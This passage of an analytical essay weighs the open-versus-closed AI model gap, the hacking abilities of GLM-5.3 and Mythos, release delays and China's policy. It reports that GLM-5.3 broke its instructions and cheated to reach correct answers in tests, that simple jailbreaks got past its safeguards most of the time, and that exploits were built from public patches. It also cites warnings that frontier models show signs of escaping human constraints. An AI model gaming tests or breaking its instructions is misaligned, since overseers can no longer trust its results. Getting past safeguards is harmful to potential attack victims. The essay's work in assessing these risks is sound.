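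An easy test can also hide the gap between open and closed models. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, an open model can match their scores and still be behind on harder work. SemiAnalysis recalls that four benchmarks made up largely of simple questions helped define the frontier in 2023.

Even good measurements of the gap soon go out of date. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

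#### Models the public cannot use

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before it released Fable 5, the first model of that class that anyone could buy. In this case, comparing open models only with public ones understates the lag by at least two months, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

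A company choosing a supplier should use the gap between public models, because it can't buy unreleased ones. A government that wants to know how long its rivals will take to match the best American laboratory needs the longer gap that includes unreleased models, which outsiders can only estimate.

### What a delay can buy

#### Time to repair software

The strongest evidence for delay comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after gaining access to the project's model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

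Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Its weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mozilla could do more than a year's work in one month, a gap of that length is useful.

But users remain exposed to a known flaw until it is fixed and they install the fix. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before they send out the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases,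 for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim who opened a malicious web page could have lost files, passwords and login cookies.

Closed models can build exploits from patches too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working exploits. Each patch that defenders publish can therefore help attackers for a while. A head start is most useful to organisations that also use it to deliver updates faster, and the number of bugs fixed overstates what the head start has achieved.

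The time also came mainly from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, and little of it came from the government. The June 12 order kept Fable 5 from the public for less than three weeks, a short time compared with any estimate of the gap between open and closed models. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for at least two weeks, during the months when they had the most to gain from it.

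#### Monitoring and correction

A developer can watch how people use a closed model and change its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did within about two weeks of Amazon's report. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and it reviews past use for signs of misuse. Zhipu cannot do any of this for a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's machine.

This is the best argument for treating open and closed models differently. But it does not justify cutting off a closed model, because the developer can monitor and correct the model only while people are using it. By this argument, the shutdown made sense only if the flaw was too dangerous to leave in place for the two weeks the repair took.

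#### Users who move to open models

Critics argue that restrictions push people towards models with weaker safeguards, which users can also remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

A closed developer might catch people who misuse its model, but no one reviews the requests they send to an open model on their own computers. A restriction therefore harms security when it moves such people to open models. The usage data do not show how many moved. A company that switches its customer service to GLM-5.2 does not become an attacker, and criminals would choose the model with the weakest safeguards regardless of US restrictions.

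Critics also say that restrictions deprive defenders of the best tools, and the order clearly did this to security teams outside the United States. Zhipu used the same argument to promote GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it said that advanced tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to users a few closed developers select. Zhipu gains from this argument, but the need is real, because attackers can exploit a flaw in widely used open-source software whether or not its volunteer maintainers were on Anthropic's list.

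#### The Kimi K2.7 result

Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could do everything in Amazon's report, so open models did not trail closed ones on those tasks. The case for delay therefore depends on whether the jailbreak made anything more possible. If it didn't, the order had drawbacks and no benefit.

The finding is much weaker evidence about Mythos's best abilities. NIST judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. If the jailbreak could have unlocked abilities that GLM-5.2 lacked, a delay of some weeks might have been worthwhile.

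On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already settled the matter. Uren read a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that governments no longer believed they could confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. CAISI's result suggests that Uren's argument was premature in June, but it was much closer to the truth two months later.

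### GLM-5.3's hacking ability

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, its hacking scores worried people more than its general ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Zhipu tested.

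Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two have the same base model, and the improvement came from further training. Other well-equipped groups could presumably do such training on weights that are already public, so a government can't assume that an open-weight model will stay as weak at hacking as it was at release.

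#### A two-week delay

Zhipu seems to have shared some of the concern. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. It also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Baptista and Chen quote one view that these steps showed Chinese risk management for open weights "becoming more sophisticated".

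OpenAI's customers also waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI could still change the safeguards after the launch, while Zhipu had only those two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but most software makers could not have fixed much in that time.

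#### What the tests found

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking in an assessment published on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Abdullahi (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 neared Mythos Preview in exploit tests. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

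Anthropic benefits from these results because it competes with Zhipu, but testers with less at stake also found strong hacking abilities. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In separate tests, the model broke its instructions to reach the right answer. That is a reason for some care with its benchmark scores, though the rule-breaking is also a concern in itself.

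Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. A hospital or volunteer project that was never on the Glasswing list can now run a model on its own code that is nearly as capable as the one available to those on the list, but anyone who wants to attack the hospital or project can use GLM-5.3 too.

#### What happened afterwards

Some people called the autumn's run of serious security problems "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the cyber risks of open models after critical flaws were disclosed in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Lambert thought the strain on security teams might be a sign of "the system working", because more people were finding and fixing flaws.

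The PHP case fits that reading better than an explanation centred on GLM-5.3, because closed models helped defenders find the flaws first and the race to install the fixes came afterwards. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

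The evidence against GLM-5.3 comes more from tests than from known attacks. The shortage of known attacks is weak reassurance, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Zhipu. Attackers were also using open tools before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In the week of the announcement, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

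### Whether China will keep its strongest models closed

Ethan Mollick told AFP that China would not want Mythos-level models to be open either if they counted as risky. His prediction was reasonable, because Chinese hospitals, for example, also run on vulnerable software, and anyone can use a published model to attack them. If he is right, the gap between open and closed models will matter less in future, because open-weight models will not have the most dangerous abilities.

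GLM-5.3 is the best test of the prediction so far, and it counts against it. The model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Zhipu knew about the danger and delayed for two weeks, but then published the weights. The Chinese government might still step in when a model reaches a higher level, since 160 is below Mythos's score, but the prediction will be impossible to test if the threshold rises with each release.

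Moonshot's releases are weaker evidence. K3 was a strong general model with modest hacking ability, so by Mollick's account Beijing had little reason to keep it closed. K3.1 Pro is nearer the frontier. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, as promised. The wait was 12 days, compared with 11 for K3, so neither the company nor the state had become noticeably more cautious about releasing Moonshot's models.

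K3.1 Pro is also relevant to the claim that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese flagship models, which critics attributed to stronger American defences against distillation. 佘 regards K3.1 Pro as the clearest counterexample. It was 64 days behind the frontier, compared with 95 for K3. However, Moonshot could have collected training data before the new defences took full effect, so its next model will be a better test of the claim.

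China's commerce ministry reportedly talked with developers about limiting foreign access. Such limits might protect the country's commercial lead as much as anyone's security. The talks did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro.

China's official tone changed on 3 November, when its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Those standards could cover the decision to publish weights, or only testing and labelling. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

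Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

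A party that believes this has a reason to restrict the most capable open weights, so Mollick may still be right. But China also has reasons to keep publishing them. Chinese developers have won customers in Europe and the United States by releasing open weights, and an American order against a closed model makes open models more attractive. The first sign of a change would probably be a Chinese developer launching a flagship model without releasing its weights within a week or two.
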